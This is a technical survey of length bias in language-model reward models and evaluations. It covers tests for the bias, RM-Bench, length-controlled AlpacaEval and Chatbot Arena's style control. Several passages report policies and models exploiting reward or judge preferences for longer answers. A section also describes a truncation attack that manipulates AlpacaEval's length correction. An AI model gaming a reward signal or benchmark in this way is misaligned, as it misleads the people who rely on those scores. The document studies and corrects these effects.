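The proposed remedy is to fix the reward in the absorbing state at 0 and to train on some paths that end early, so that the data compare continuing with having stopped. Without such paths, learning from summed rewards did worse in 100 randomly generated grid worlds, and much worse on human preferences. Pairs of complete responses with different lengths provide similar information if the software counts the reward after EOS as zero. However, if labellers generally prefer longer answers, training on these pairs can also build that preference into the constant.

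Knox and colleagues acknowledge that zero may be the wrong value for the time after the end, because people may not consider that time worthless. For example, ending a task can free the agent for other useful work. Similarly, a reader who finishes a short answer can move on to something else, but the answer gets no credit for the time it saves if that time is valued at zero.

Some changes to token rewards create no length effect. Rafailov and colleagues treat two reward functions as equivalent if they differ at each step by Φ(next state) − Φ(current state), where Φ is any function of the text so far. When these differences are added up over a response, all the Φ values cancel except the first and last. Two responses to the same prompt have the same first value, and if Φ is zero after EOS, they also have the same last value, so the comparison between them stays the same whatever their lengths.

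People may also judge a response by more than the rewards it has collected. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, discuss a model of preferences based on regret, which is how far a sequence of choices falls short of the best possible one. For two finished responses to the same prompt, regret and summed reward predict the same preference, because both responses start from the same place and can earn no more reward. An unfinished response can still earn reward, and its regret accounts for the best possible continuation, so a person who judges by regret could prefer a promising fragment to a mediocre complete answer. Summed reward counts only what the fragment has earned so far.

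### Scoring partial responses on purpose

Some methods need scores for unfinished text. In reward-guided decoding, for example, the reward model helps choose each token while the language model stays unchanged. Rashid and colleagues take the ten most probable next tokens, score the partial response that each would produce, and add a multiple of that score to the token's log-probability. They criticize earlier methods, particularly ARGS, for doing this with a reward model trained only on complete responses. If such a model output 0 until the end, it would influence only the last token.

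To solve this, the researchers also train the reward model on partial responses. If people preferred response A to response B, the first i tokens of A count as preferred to the first i tokens of B. These labels are crude, since two responses may begin almost identically, but with unlimited data the score difference converges to a useful quantity, the probability that a response with one beginning is preferred to a response with the other. When the responses differ in length, the researchers pad the shorter one to match the longer. Past the end of the shorter response, training compares a finished text plus padding with an unfinished one, so the treatment of padding affects what the model learns here too.

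On summaries of Reddit posts, a separate reward model gave the new method an average score of 2.36, ARGS 1.57 and ordinary sampling −0.11, with standard errors of 0.2 to 0.3. ARGS did much better than no guidance, so its scores for partial text carried some information, even though training did not guarantee this. On dialogue, the new method led ARGS by about 0.1, less than the standard error. The best of ten complete responses scored far higher there, at 0.17 against −0.88. Each test used only 100 samples, and the language models dated from 2023 or earlier.

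Nikulkov's 2026 method, Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling, trains the output at every token to predict the final score. If a certain beginning leads to a response that scores 2 half the time and −1 half the time, the output there should be 0.5. The method adds two penalties to the Bradley-Terry loss:

lookahead penalty = sum over positions of (output here − final output)²

smoothness penalty = sum over positions of (output here − output at the next token)²

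In both cases the second term is a fixed target, so training moves the earlier output toward the later one without adjusting the final score. Squared error is smallest when the prediction equals the average outcome, so the penalties push each output toward an expected final score. The penalty weights have to be small. In a test on Llama 3.1 8B with only the lookahead penalty, raising its weight from 0.01 to 1 cut accuracy on complete responses from 92.7% to 72.8%.

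With the chosen weights, accuracy on complete responses stayed within 0.6 percentage points of an ordinary reward model's for all seven base models. Accuracy at the halfway point rose from 60.1% to 88.9% for the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters, and from 51.1% to 84.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. A 1.7-billion-parameter model improved less, from 52.3% to 57.6%. At that size, an implicit reward reached 75.3% at the halfway point but was less accurate on complete responses.

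The outputs can also show where a response goes wrong. One response to a request for the first ten Fibonacci numbers gave 10 in place of 8. The score dropped sharply at that token and partly recovered as correct numbers followed. The score also fell when another response added an unrequested eleventh number. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the mistake in a worked mathematical solution, the method reached an average F1 score of 44.9 out of 100. The best comparable model trained only on whether final answers were right reached 43.2, and a much larger model trained on labels for individual steps reached 78.3.

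The method can also reduce the memory and time needed for PPO, a common algorithm for training policies. PPO normally needs a second network to predict the final score from partial text. Using one frozen model for both scoring and prediction cut peak memory by 27% and the time per training step by 19%, with similar reward scores. In a variant with a small trainable add-on, an LLM judge preferred the resulting policy in 33.7% of comparisons and the policy from ordinary PPO in 34.3%. The rest were ties or cases where the judge's preference changed with the order of the answers.

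Using the change in output from one token to the next as the token reward avoids the offset problem. These changes add up to the final score, so adding 0.5 to every output raises the total by 0.5 regardless of the response's length. But the output for an unfinished response is a forecast, and Nikulkov found that these forecasts are only approximate. They are also based on how responses in the training data continue. The score of a response cut off at the length limit would therefore reflect an ending that was never written, so a policy trained on such scores would still need a penalty for a missing EOS token.

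### Summing and averaging

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning*, train a network that gives each token a reward between 0 and 1. Summing these rewards tends to favour longer texts because no token can lower the total. For example, 100 tokens with rewards of 0.1 each have a higher total than ten with rewards of 0.9 each. They therefore also tried averaging the rewards and multiplying by the mean length of the responses being compared, to keep the scale similar.

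In the earlier example the mean length is 4, so A scores 4 × 0.5 = 2.0 and B scores 4 × 0.2 = 0.8. Adding 0.5 to every token's reward raises the scores to 4.0 and 2.8, so A still leads by 1.2. Averaging makes the constant cancel without any padding. If the software does pad, it has to divide by the number of real tokens, because counting two zero-reward padding steps would lower A's average from 0.5 to 0.3.

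Adding a sentence that is useful, but less useful than the rest, raises a response's summed score but lowers its average. For example, if A gains a fourth token worth 0.3, its sum rises from 1.5 to 1.8 but its average falls from 0.5 to 0.45. A policy trained on the average could therefore score well by giving only its best point.

In Yang and colleagues' experiments on news summaries, averaging scored slightly higher than summing on ROUGE-1, which counts words shared with a reference summary. The scores were 40.94 against 40.70 on one dataset and 33.62 against 33.27 on the other, and the variation between training runs was below 0.1. The models were small and the preferences came from an automatic metric, so the results are weak evidence of what people would prefer in long answers.

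The researchers also tried a soft maximum, which emphasises the best tokens, and a soft minimum, which emphasises the worst. Both formulas add up a term for every token without dividing by the number of tokens, so length affects both, although the researchers describe the soft minimum as unaffected by it. If all tokens earn the same reward, doubling the length raises the soft maximum by about 1.4 at their setting, before scaling, and lowers the soft minimum by the same amount, which is more than the whole range of a token's reward. The soft maximum gave the worst summaries of the four methods. Yang and colleagues say this is because a few keywords rarely make a good summary, but the bonus for length may also have contributed.

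A January 2025 update reports follow-up work that rewards complete segments of text instead of single tokens. If the segment rewards were summed, adding a positive constant to each would favour responses with more segments, so the comparison would depend on how the software divides the text. Some variants of DPO divide by the number of tokens for similar reasons.

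## Testing a reward model for length bias

Once an auditor has ruled out software faults and set aside unfinished responses, any remaining link between score and length comes from the reward model or from the responses. Four tests help distinguish these two causes. The easiest only requires counting tokens in a dataset, without a reward model. The most informative requires new versions of responses that differ in length but not in content. In each test, length should mean the number of tokens in the response, excluding the prompt and padding.

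### Always choosing the longer response

The baseline for the other tests is a rule that ignores the text and picks the longer response in every pair. Its accuracy is

length-rule accuracy = (pairs where people preferred the longer response) / (all pairs)

leaving out pairs of equal length. The count takes seconds, but it describes only the dataset. If the rule gets 60% and a reward model gets 71%, the model might rely on length heavily or not at all.

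It is still worth counting how often the longer response is the right choice, because a benchmark can be skewed toward either longer or shorter responses. *RewardBench* (2024) chose pairs so that the better response would be about as long as the worse one, or shorter. *Foundational Autoraters* (2024) later counted how often the longer response was the right choice in each category: 79.1% in Chat, 41.9% in Safety, 35.7% in Coding, 29.6% in Chat Hard and 6.5% in Math. A rule that picked the longer response in Chat and the shorter one everywhere else would therefore average about 73% accuracy across the five categories.

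In four of RewardBench's five categories, the correct response is usually the shorter one, so a correction that lowers the scores of long responses could improve a reward model's results even if the model had no length bias. This affects how to read *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024), which adjusted the scores of 33 reward models for length, found that nearly all of them then did better on RewardBench, and took this as a sign that length bias was common.

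### Score and length among responses to one prompt

This test needs no human labels. The auditor samples several responses to each prompt, scores them, and computes the Pearson correlation between length and score for that prompt. The coefficient runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the points follow a straight line. The result is the average over M prompts:

within-prompt correlation = (1/M) × sum over prompts of corr(length, score)

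*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) used eight responses per prompt, so a test with 500 prompts would take 4,000 generations and 4,000 scores. The test needs many prompts because the correlation between length and score is very noisy with only eight points. Even if the two are unrelated, the correlation for one prompt will typically be about 0.38 away from zero. Averaging over 2,000 prompts reduces this noise to about 0.01.

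Keeping the prompts separate matters because a reward model can add a different constant to its scores for each prompt. Suppose three answers to a factual question have 20, 40 and 60 tokens and score 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8, while three essays have 300, 320 and 340 tokens and score 5.2, 5.0 and 4.8. Within each prompt, longer responses score lower, and the correlation between length and score is −1. If the auditor pools all six responses, the correlation is +0.98. Fein and colleagues found a milder version of this effect in real data from five reward models, where the average size of the correlation was 0.32 when they pooled responses to different prompts and 0.10 when they computed it within prompts. The within-prompt correlation is the relevant one for best-of-n sampling and most policy training, which compare responses to the same prompt.

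Even within prompts, a correlation between length and score does not by itself establish length bias. The coefficient also measures how consistently the score changes with length, not how much it changes. If eight scores have a correlation of 1 with length but span only 0.02 points, the predicted preference for the longest response over the shortest is just 50.5%. An auditor should therefore also report how many points the score changes per 100 tokens.

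The coefficient can also understate a bias that isn't linear in length. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* fitted a flexible curve to a reward model's scores and found that they rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off or fell slightly. Unfinished responses can hide a bias too, because they are the longest in the sample and often get low scores.

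### Accuracy when people prefer the longer or the shorter response

With labelled pairs, the auditor can compute accuracy separately for the pairs where people preferred the longer response and those where they preferred the shorter one:

length gap = accuracy when the longer response is better − accuracy when the shorter one is better

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) uses this formula for models that judge answers about images, and it works equally well for reward models. A positive gap means the model is more accurate when the longer response is better. The test requires two scores per pair and no new labels.

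Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs, and people preferred the longer response in 600 of them. Suppose also that a reward model is right on 85% of those 600 pairs and on 50% of the other 400.

| Pairs | Number | Reward model correct | Length-only rule correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| People preferred the longer response | 600 | 510 (85%) | 600 (100%) |
| People preferred the shorter response | 400 | 200 (50%) | 0 (0%) |
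| All pairs | 1,000 | 710 (71%) | 600 (60%) |
| Average of the two groups | | 67.5% | 50% |

The model is 71% accurate overall, but it does no better than guessing when the shorter response is better. Its accuracy is 35 percentage points higher when the longer response is better, with a standard error of about 3 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap. The average of the two groups' accuracies, 67.5%, estimates the model's accuracy on a dataset with equal numbers of each kind of pair, where the length-only rule would get 50%.

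The table also shows that the model picked the longer response in 710 pairs, 510 where people picked it too and 200 where they picked the shorter one. People picked the longer response in only 600 pairs, so the model exaggerates their tendency to pick it.

A gap can also arise without length bias if one group is harder than the other. For example, a model that ignores length might be right on 90% of pairs with a clear winner and 60% of close ones. If 400 of the 600 pairs won by the longer response have a clear winner, the model gets 80% of that group right. If only 100 of the 400 pairs won by the shorter response have a clear winner, it gets 67.5% of those right. The 12.5-point gap comes entirely from difficulty. This pattern is plausible when longer answers tend to be better, because short answers that win will often win narrowly. Comparing groups with similar levels of human agreement would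 reduce the problem, but requires several labels per pair.

### Edited pairs

The strongest test changes the length of a response while keeping its content as constant as possible. The simplest measure is the average score of the long versions minus that of the short ones, but its size depends on the scale of the reward model's scores. Fein and colleagues avoid this by comparing both versions with the same wrong answer:

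verbosity gap = share of long correct answers that outscore the wrong one − share of short correct answers that do

The researchers used GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers took one correct and one incorrect solution, which averaged 171 and 184 words respectively. The same model then rewrote the correct solution with more explanation and the same final answer, which raised its average length to 477 words. If a reward model scores only correctness, the gap between its scores for the two correct solutions should be zero.

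The edits take work to produce and check. In this experiment, the check for correctness came before the rewriting, so a long version could contain a new mistake, and an accurate reward model would be right to score it lower. Correctness is also unusually easy to hold fixed in maths, and Fein and colleagues acknowledge that the trade-off between length and correctness is harder to measure in open-ended writing.

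*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of edited responses to 1,327 prompts about general knowledge, safety, maths and code. Each prompt has a correct and an incorrect response, each written in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown headings, lists and bold type. Comparing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt. "Hard accuracy" is the average accuracy on the three comparisons in which the incorrect response has the more elaborate style, "easy accuracy" on the three in which the correct response does, and "normal accuracy" on the three in which the styles match.

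In one example, a 2024 reward model scored a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat at 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered the score only to 4.47. Adding a closing clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised the score to 4.66, an increase 19 times as large as the drop caused by the error. By the Bradley-Terry rule, these scores imply a probability of about 54% that the longer wrong sentence is preferred to the correct one.

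Hard accuracy reflects differences in content and formatting as well as length. GPT-4o produced the concise versions by summarising the detailed ones, so they contain less information. In the chat category they must omit a lot, because the correct responses average 40 tokens in the concise style and 351 in detailed plain text. Two of the three hard comparisons also change the Markdown. The third compares a concise correct response with a detailed incorrect one in plain text, so examining it separately gives a better measure of length bias.

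### How the bias arises in training

In 2023, Singhal and colleagues traced length bias from the training data to the reward model. They trained reward models based on Llama 7B on three datasets. WebGPT contains human judgments of answers to general questions, Stack contains technical answers ranked by upvotes, and RLCD contains dialogue responses ranked according to the instructions used to generate them.

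| Dataset | Length-rule accuracy | Reward model accuracy | Within-prompt correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 |

The correlations are much stronger than you would expect from the imbalances in the data, and the dataset with the smallest imbalance produced the highest correlation. This is because length-rule accuracy measures how often the longer response wins, while the correlation measures how much of the variation in the scores follows length, which also depends on what else the model has learned.

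Suppose that a model can learn nothing from WebGPT except which response is longer. The Bradley-Terry loss is then smallest when the longer response scores ln(0.557/0.443), or about 0.23 points, above the shorter one. This is a small bonus, and it correctly predicts a 55.7% preference. But nothing else moves the scores, so the longer response gets the higher score every time. If the model also learns other features that vary independently of length, and the length part of the score is a straight line, the correlation becomes

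correlation = s_L / √(s_L² + s_O²)

where s_L is the standard deviation of the part of the score due to length and s_O that of everything else. With s_L at 0.2, the correlation is 0.32 if s_O is 0.6 and 0.71 if s_O is also 0.2. A weak preference for length can therefore dominate the scores of a model that has learned little else.

This fits WebGPT well, since the reward model there beat the length-only rule by only about six percentage points. It fits RLCD less well, since the model there beat the rule by 17 points and still had a correlation of 0.67 with length, so many of the other features it learned probably correlate with length. Singhal and colleagues found that the correlation on RLCD remained strong after they balanced the data by length.

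To see which training pairs mattered, the researchers trained reward models for five epochs (passes through the data) and recorded, for each pair, the score of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. Most differences stayed near zero, which suggests that the models learned little from most pairs. The researchers then grouped the pairs by this difference and computed the length rule's accuracy in each group. In most pairs that the models confidently got right, people had preferred the longer response. In the overwhelming majority of pairs that they confidently got wrong, the models had favoured the longer response and people had not. The pattern was clearest on WebGPT.

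Singhal and colleagues suggest that a small set of easy pairs, in which the longer response wins, disproportionately influences training. The grouping alone doesn't prove this, because any model whose scores rise with length will confidently rank pairs correctly when the longer response won and incorrectly when it lost.

The direction of the bias depends on what the labels reward. When the same researchers trained a model on judgments of harmlessness, its scores had a within-prompt correlation with length of about −0.3, probably because a short refusal is rarely harmful. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness judgments. When they plotted its scores for 4,000 responses against length on a logarithmic scale, the scores rose clearly with length. The plot does not separate prompts or control for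 quality, so it is weaker evidence than a within-prompt correlation, but it shows that including harmlessness judgments did not cancel the preference for length.

Human preferences can link reward to length, and so can rubrics, which are checklists for grading a response. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a study of training with rubrics in which items that require something to be present carried 90.2% of the weight. Longer responses to the same prompt satisfied more of these items, but items that require something to be absent showed no such relation.

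### How recent reward models do

*Reward Bias Substitution* lists studies from 2020 to 2026 that found that reward scores correlated with response length independently of quality. The size and direction of the effect now vary considerably between models and tests.

Within-prompt correlations are much lower in the later measurements. In 2024, *RLHF Workflow* sampled eight responses to each of 2,000 prompts and found an average correlation of 0.19 for UltraRM-13B, an older reward model, and 0.06 for its own model. In 2026, Fein and colleagues used 64 responses per prompt and found correlations from −0.06 to 0.17 on the open-ended instructions of AlpacaEval. The comparison with 2023 is rough because the prompts and the models that wrote the responses differ.

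Using a newer base model does not by itself remove length bias. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) used the split-accuracy test on reward models trained from Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B with part of Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data. People had preferred the longer response in 58% of the test pairs. The Qwen model was right on 80.7% of those pairs and 56.9% of the rest, a gap of about 24 points. The Gemma model was right on 80.9% and 47.6%, a gap of about 33 points, and was slightly worse than chance when the shorter response was better. These gaps are not visible in the models' overall accuracies of 70.1% and 66.4%.

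RM-Bench's results from October 2024 showed a strong preference for elaborate responses. The model with the best average, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, had an accuracy of 89.0% on easy comparisons, 74.7% on normal ones and 46.6% on hard ones. Its hard accuracy was only 28.4% in maths and 30.7% in code. Of the top 20 models, 13 were below 50% on hard comparisons. One of the 20, a version of SOLAR-10.7B scored by its implicit reward, had the opposite tendency, with 57.5% easy and 69.4% hard accuracy. These figures are now out of date, and they combine the effects of length, detail and Markdown.

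In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a standard reward model from Llama 3.1 8B and found a correlation of 0.53 between length and score on RM-Bench's responses. The preferred responses in the training data were shorter on average (623 tokens against 707, including the prompt), so they conclude that standard training can produce a preference for length even when the data do not favour it. The evidence for this is incomplete, because a few very long rejected responses could raise the rejected average above the preferred one even if the longer response won most pairs. The correlation also appears to pool responses to different prompts.

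*PIKA* (2025) scored five responses to each of 5,000 prompts. The longest response got the top score for 30.8% of prompts, about one and a half times the 20% expected by chance, and the pooled correlation between length and score was 0.31. *PIKA* concludes that length was not the dominant factor, which is fair, but longer responses still tended to score higher.

Fein and colleagues (2026) applied several of the tests to the same five reward models, so their study allows the most direct comparison between tests. The pooled correlations use responses from RewardBench 2.

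| Reward model | Short correct answer beats wrong one | Long correct answer beats wrong one | Within-prompt correlation, AlpacaEval | Within-prompt correlation, GSM8K | Pooled correlation, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.168 | 0.297 | 0.611 |
| AllenAI Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −0.061 | 0.030 | 0.369 |
| Skywork V2 Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.134 | 0.022 | 0.267 |
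| Skywork V2 Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 0.065 | −0.005 | 0.296 |
| Skywork V2 Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 0.088 | −0.024 | 0.465 |

The older DeBERTa model favoured longer responses on every test. It did not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones at ordinary lengths, but it picked the correct solution 83.7% of the time when that solution was much longer than the incorrect one.

The tests give conflicting results for the four newer models. All four have clearly positive pooled correlations on RewardBench 2, which would suggest a preference for long responses. But lengthening a correct maths solution lowered its chance of beating a wrong one by 7.5 to 25 points. Fein and colleagues attribute this drop to developers overcorrecting when they curated training data to remove the preference for verbosity. The AllenAI model had the largest drop, and its correlation on AlpacaEval is also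 slightly negative.

Differences in the responses may explain much of the disagreement. A naturally long answer often contains more information than a short one, while the rewritten maths solutions mostly added words. A reward model that rewards information and penalises filler would produce both results. Pooling prompts probably also inflates the RewardBench 2 figures. Mistakes from rewriting could account for part of the maths penalty. An auditor could test this by checking the long solutions for errors and recomputing the gap on the correct ones.

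## Comparing models with response length held equal

When evaluators compare two language models, one model usually writes longer responses, and the evaluators may favor it for the extra length. A length-controlled comparison estimates which model would win if both wrote at the same length. It needs only the verdicts and the response lengths, so it works with human voters, LLM judges and reward models.

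### OpenAI's 2020 summarization study

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used an early version of the method in the OpenAI Reddit summarization project that Huang and colleagues later reproduced. It compared supervised models, trained to imitate human-written summaries, with models trained against a reward model. To limit the effect of length, the study kept only posts whose human-written summary had 24 to 48 tokens. Labellers preferred longer summaries even within this range, and the feedback-trained models tended to write summaries near the upper limit, longer than the human-written ones.

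Given two summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model, labellers picked the longer one 56.9% of the time, and the reward model of the same size scored it higher 60.3% of the time. This preference for longer summaries was mild, but it can still distort a ranking if one model nearly always writes more.

To remove the effect, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to the labellers' choices. It had two kinds of input, the identity of each policy and the logarithm of the ratio of the two lengths. In the notation of the Bradley-Terry model, this amounts to

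P(A preferred to B) = σ(s_A − s_B + k × ln(length of A / length of B))

where s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two policies and k is the effect of length. Once the regression has estimated these numbers, setting the log ratio to zero gives the predicted preference at equal length. For example, if k were 1 and two equally strong policies wrote 44 and 34 tokens, the longer summary would win about 56% of the time. The length-controlled figure would be 50%.

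Length differences explained about a third of the gap between the feedback-trained and supervised models with 6.7 billion parameters. Controlling for length reduced labellers' preference for the feedback-trained models over the human-written summaries by about 5 percentage points, but the larger model still won about 65% of the time. It also beat the supervised model at every summary length examined.

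### Length-controlled AlpacaEval, term by term

AlpacaEval is an automatic benchmark with 805 instructions. The tested model and a fixed baseline model both answer each one, and an LLM judge estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. In the 2024 version, GPT-4 Turbo was both the baseline and the judge.

Developers learned that longer answers raised a model's position on the leaderboard. In response, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimated what the win rate would be if the tested model's answers were as long as the baseline's. They treated length as a mediator, a variable on the path from a cause to its effect. The choice of model affects the verdict directly, through the quality of the answers, and indirectly, through their length. They aimed to remove only the indirect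 effect.

Their regression predicts each verdict from three terms:

P(m preferred to b on instruction x) = σ(model term + length term + instruction term)

model term = θ_m − θ_b

length term = φ × tanh(d / s)

instruction term = (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x

Here m is the tested model and b the baseline.

The model term is the difference in overall strength, as in an ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

In the length term, d is the length of the tested model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of these differences. Dividing d by s expresses the difference in standard deviations. The tanh function compresses the result to between −1 and 1, because the researchers expected each further increase in length to matter less. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length affects the verdicts, and each tested model has its own.

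The instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder than others for the baseline. Each instruction x has a difficulty γ_x, and the ψ values determine how much that difficulty affects each model. The term makes the estimate more precise by explaining variation unrelated to length.

The researchers estimate the difficulties once, from all models together, and then fit the other numbers for each model separately. Adding a new model to the leaderboard therefore doesn't change the older results.

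Setting the length term to zero gives the length-controlled win rate:

controlled win rate = 100 × average over instructions of σ(model term + instruction term)

Suppose the model term is −0.2, the length coefficient is 0.9, the standardized difference is 1 and the instruction term is zero. Since tanh(1) is about 0.76, the length term is about 0.69. The sum is 0.49, which gives a win rate of σ(0.49), or about 62%. The model appears to beat the baseline, but at equal length the length term is zero, and the regression predicts a win rate of σ(−0.2), or about 45%. If the model's answers were two standard deviations longer instead of one, its raw win rate would be 66%, and even longer answers could not raise it above 67%.

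The corrected figure still behaves like a win rate. A baseline compared with itself gets exactly 50%, because every term is zero. Swapping the two models reverses the sign of every term, so if one model gets 45%, the other gets 55%.

### What the control changed

Dubois and colleagues tested the benchmark by asking the same models for answers that were as concise or as detailed as possible. Each cell of the table gives the raw win rate, then the length-controlled win rate, both in percent.

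| Model | Concise prompt | Standard prompt | Verbose prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 → 41.9 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 64.3 → 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 → 23.0 | 18.3 → 23.7 | 24.6 → 23.2 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | 9.4 → 21.6 | 15.8 → 30.2 | 23.2 → 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 18.2 | 15.7 → 25.3 | 24.4 → 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 → 15.8 | 9.2 → 19.3 | 12.8 → 22.0 |

Prompt wording alone moved GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate by 41 percentage points. Controlling for length reduced that range to about 10 points and almost eliminated Mixtral's. Claude 2.1's range fell only from 15 points to 12, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's rose slightly. However, both models' win rates were higher overall after the control, so their ranges were smaller relative to their win rates. Claude 2.1's best win rate was 2.7 times its worst before the control and 1.7 times afterwards.

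The remaining differences are not necessarily bias, because a model that answers briefly may leave out something useful, and a fair judge would notice the omission.

Controlling for length mostly helped models that wrote less than the baseline. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 rose 20 places as its win rate went from 15.8% to 30.2%. Several open models trained on preference data fell in the ranking. Dubois and colleagues consider their fall consistent with the idea that such models had exploited the benchmark's length bias.

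Controlling for length also brought the benchmark's ranking closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. The rank correlation across 38 models rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The improvement had a p-value of 0.07, so it could be due to chance, although that isn't the most likely explanation.

Agreement with Chatbot Arena is also an indirect test. Its users favour longer answers too, so a benchmark that completely removed the effect of length might agree with their votes less well. The higher correlation suggests that the GPT-4 judge had favoured length more than people did, but it doesn't establish that the regression removed the right amount of that effect.

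### The truncation attack and two other corrections

Because each model has its own length coefficient, a developer can manipulate it. Suppose a developer leaves 40 of a model's 805 answers intact, choosing ones that are about as long as the baseline's and win 70% of the time, and cuts the other 765 to a few characters so that they always lose. The raw win rate is then about 3.5%. But a regression can attribute the short answers' losses to their length, and with the length term set to zero, it would predict a win rate near 70%.

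Dubois and colleagues tried this attack on answers from GPT-4. The truncated answers had a raw win rate of 3.7%, and the simplest version of the control raised it to 25.9%. They then added regularization, a penalty that discourages a large length coefficient, so that the regression attributes poor results to length only where the model term can't explain them. This lowered the manipulated win rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure, and had almost no effect on ordinary models.

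Failed generations could produce the same pattern by accident. If a server error leaves a tenth of a model's answers empty, the regression may attribute those losses to length and partly discount them, so it is worth counting empty and very short answers before fitting it.

The researchers compared their method with two simpler corrections that others had proposed. The length-balanced win rate is the average of two win rates, one for instructions where the model's answer is longer than the baseline's and one for instructions where it is shorter. The length-normalized win rate divides the raw win rate by a function of the average length difference.

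| Method | Gain from truncation (points) | Relative spread across prompt wordings | Correlation with Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.0 | 26% | 0.94 |
| Length-controlled | 8.5 | 10% | 0.98 |
| Length-normalized | 3.6 | 15% | 0.96 |
| Length-balanced | 40.8 | 15% | 0.95 |

The length-balanced method is easy to exploit because a tiny group of answers counts for half the result. If 20 long answers win 90% of the time and 785 truncated ones win 1% of the time, the balanced win rate is about 45%. Length normalization withstood the attack best, but its results lack some basic properties of a win rate, such as two opponents' figures adding up to 100%.

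### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Human votes can be corrected in the same way. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the research group behind Chatbot Arena added four features to the Bradley-Terry regression that produces its ranking: answer length and the numbers of Markdown headers, lists and bold elements. For each feature, the regression uses the relative difference between the two answers,

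(amount in A − amount in B) / (amount in A + amount in B)

and then normalizes it so that the coefficients are comparable. Dividing by the sum makes 20 extra tokens count for more in a short answer. Answers of 40 and 20 tokens have a relative difference of 0.33, and answers of 520 and 500 tokens have one of 0.02.

LMSYS fitted the regression with different sets of features and got these coefficients:

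| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and Markdown | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Length only | 0.267 | | | |
| Markdown only | | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |

Length had by far the largest effect. A one-unit increase in the normalized length feature raised a model's chance of beating an equally strong one from 50% to about 56%. The coefficient for lists was more than three times as large when the regression left length out. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so a regression without length attributes some of length's effect to lists.

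Controlling for all four features moved Grok-2 mini from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th, and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. Length control alone moved Claude 3 Opus only to 14th, while Markdown control alone moved it to 8th. A feature with a small coefficient can still shift a model's rank substantially if the model's formatting differs greatly from its competitors'.

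Unlike AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena estimates a single length coefficient for all models. This should make the truncation attack harder, since one model's votes have little influence on a shared coefficient. But if voters' response to length depends on which model wrote the answer, the correction will be too large for some models and too small for others.

The site, now called Arena, still uses style control and has extended it. In 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* reported a regression that also included sentiment and emoji. Length still had a coefficient of 0.238, compared with 0.029 for headers. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), in May 2026 the site added terms for two biases in a new kind of vote, one toward the answer on the left and one toward models from the same organization as the model that wrote the earlier turns.

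The current site carries the original explanation under the title *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang. A separate tracking site, LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, labels the text ranking of 28 October 2026 "style control, default view", so visitors apparently see the style-controlled ranking first. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a competing leaderboard that also uses the method, with controls for length, Markdown and loading time.

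### What the estimate assumes

A regression always produces a length-controlled number, even when the data can't support one. That number estimates the preference at equal length only under four assumptions.

Setting the length term to zero discards everything the term captures, which is justified only if length is not part of quality. If longer answers win because readers value the extra content, the control removes deserved credit along with the bias. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged this difficulty in 2020, noting that whether a shorter or longer summary is better might depend on how the reader values brevity and coverage.

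Hu and colleagues provide evidence against this assumption. They divide an answer's quality into desirability, which covers properties such as correctness and consistency, and information mass, the amount of information in the answer. They measure information mass by conditional entropy, roughly how hard the answer is to predict from the question. Information mass rose with the number of words in GPT-4's answers.

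When the researchers asked GPT-4 to fill its answers with broad, unrelated details while keeping the information mass about the same, its win rate fell well below 50%. When they asked for detailed, relevant and logical answers, its win rate rose from 50% to 70% on AlpacaEval. If longer answers win mainly because they contain more information, as these results suggest, a length-controlled win rate measures something narrower than which model's answers people prefer. Entropy is an imperfect measure of useful content, though, because irrelevant facts are also hard to predict.

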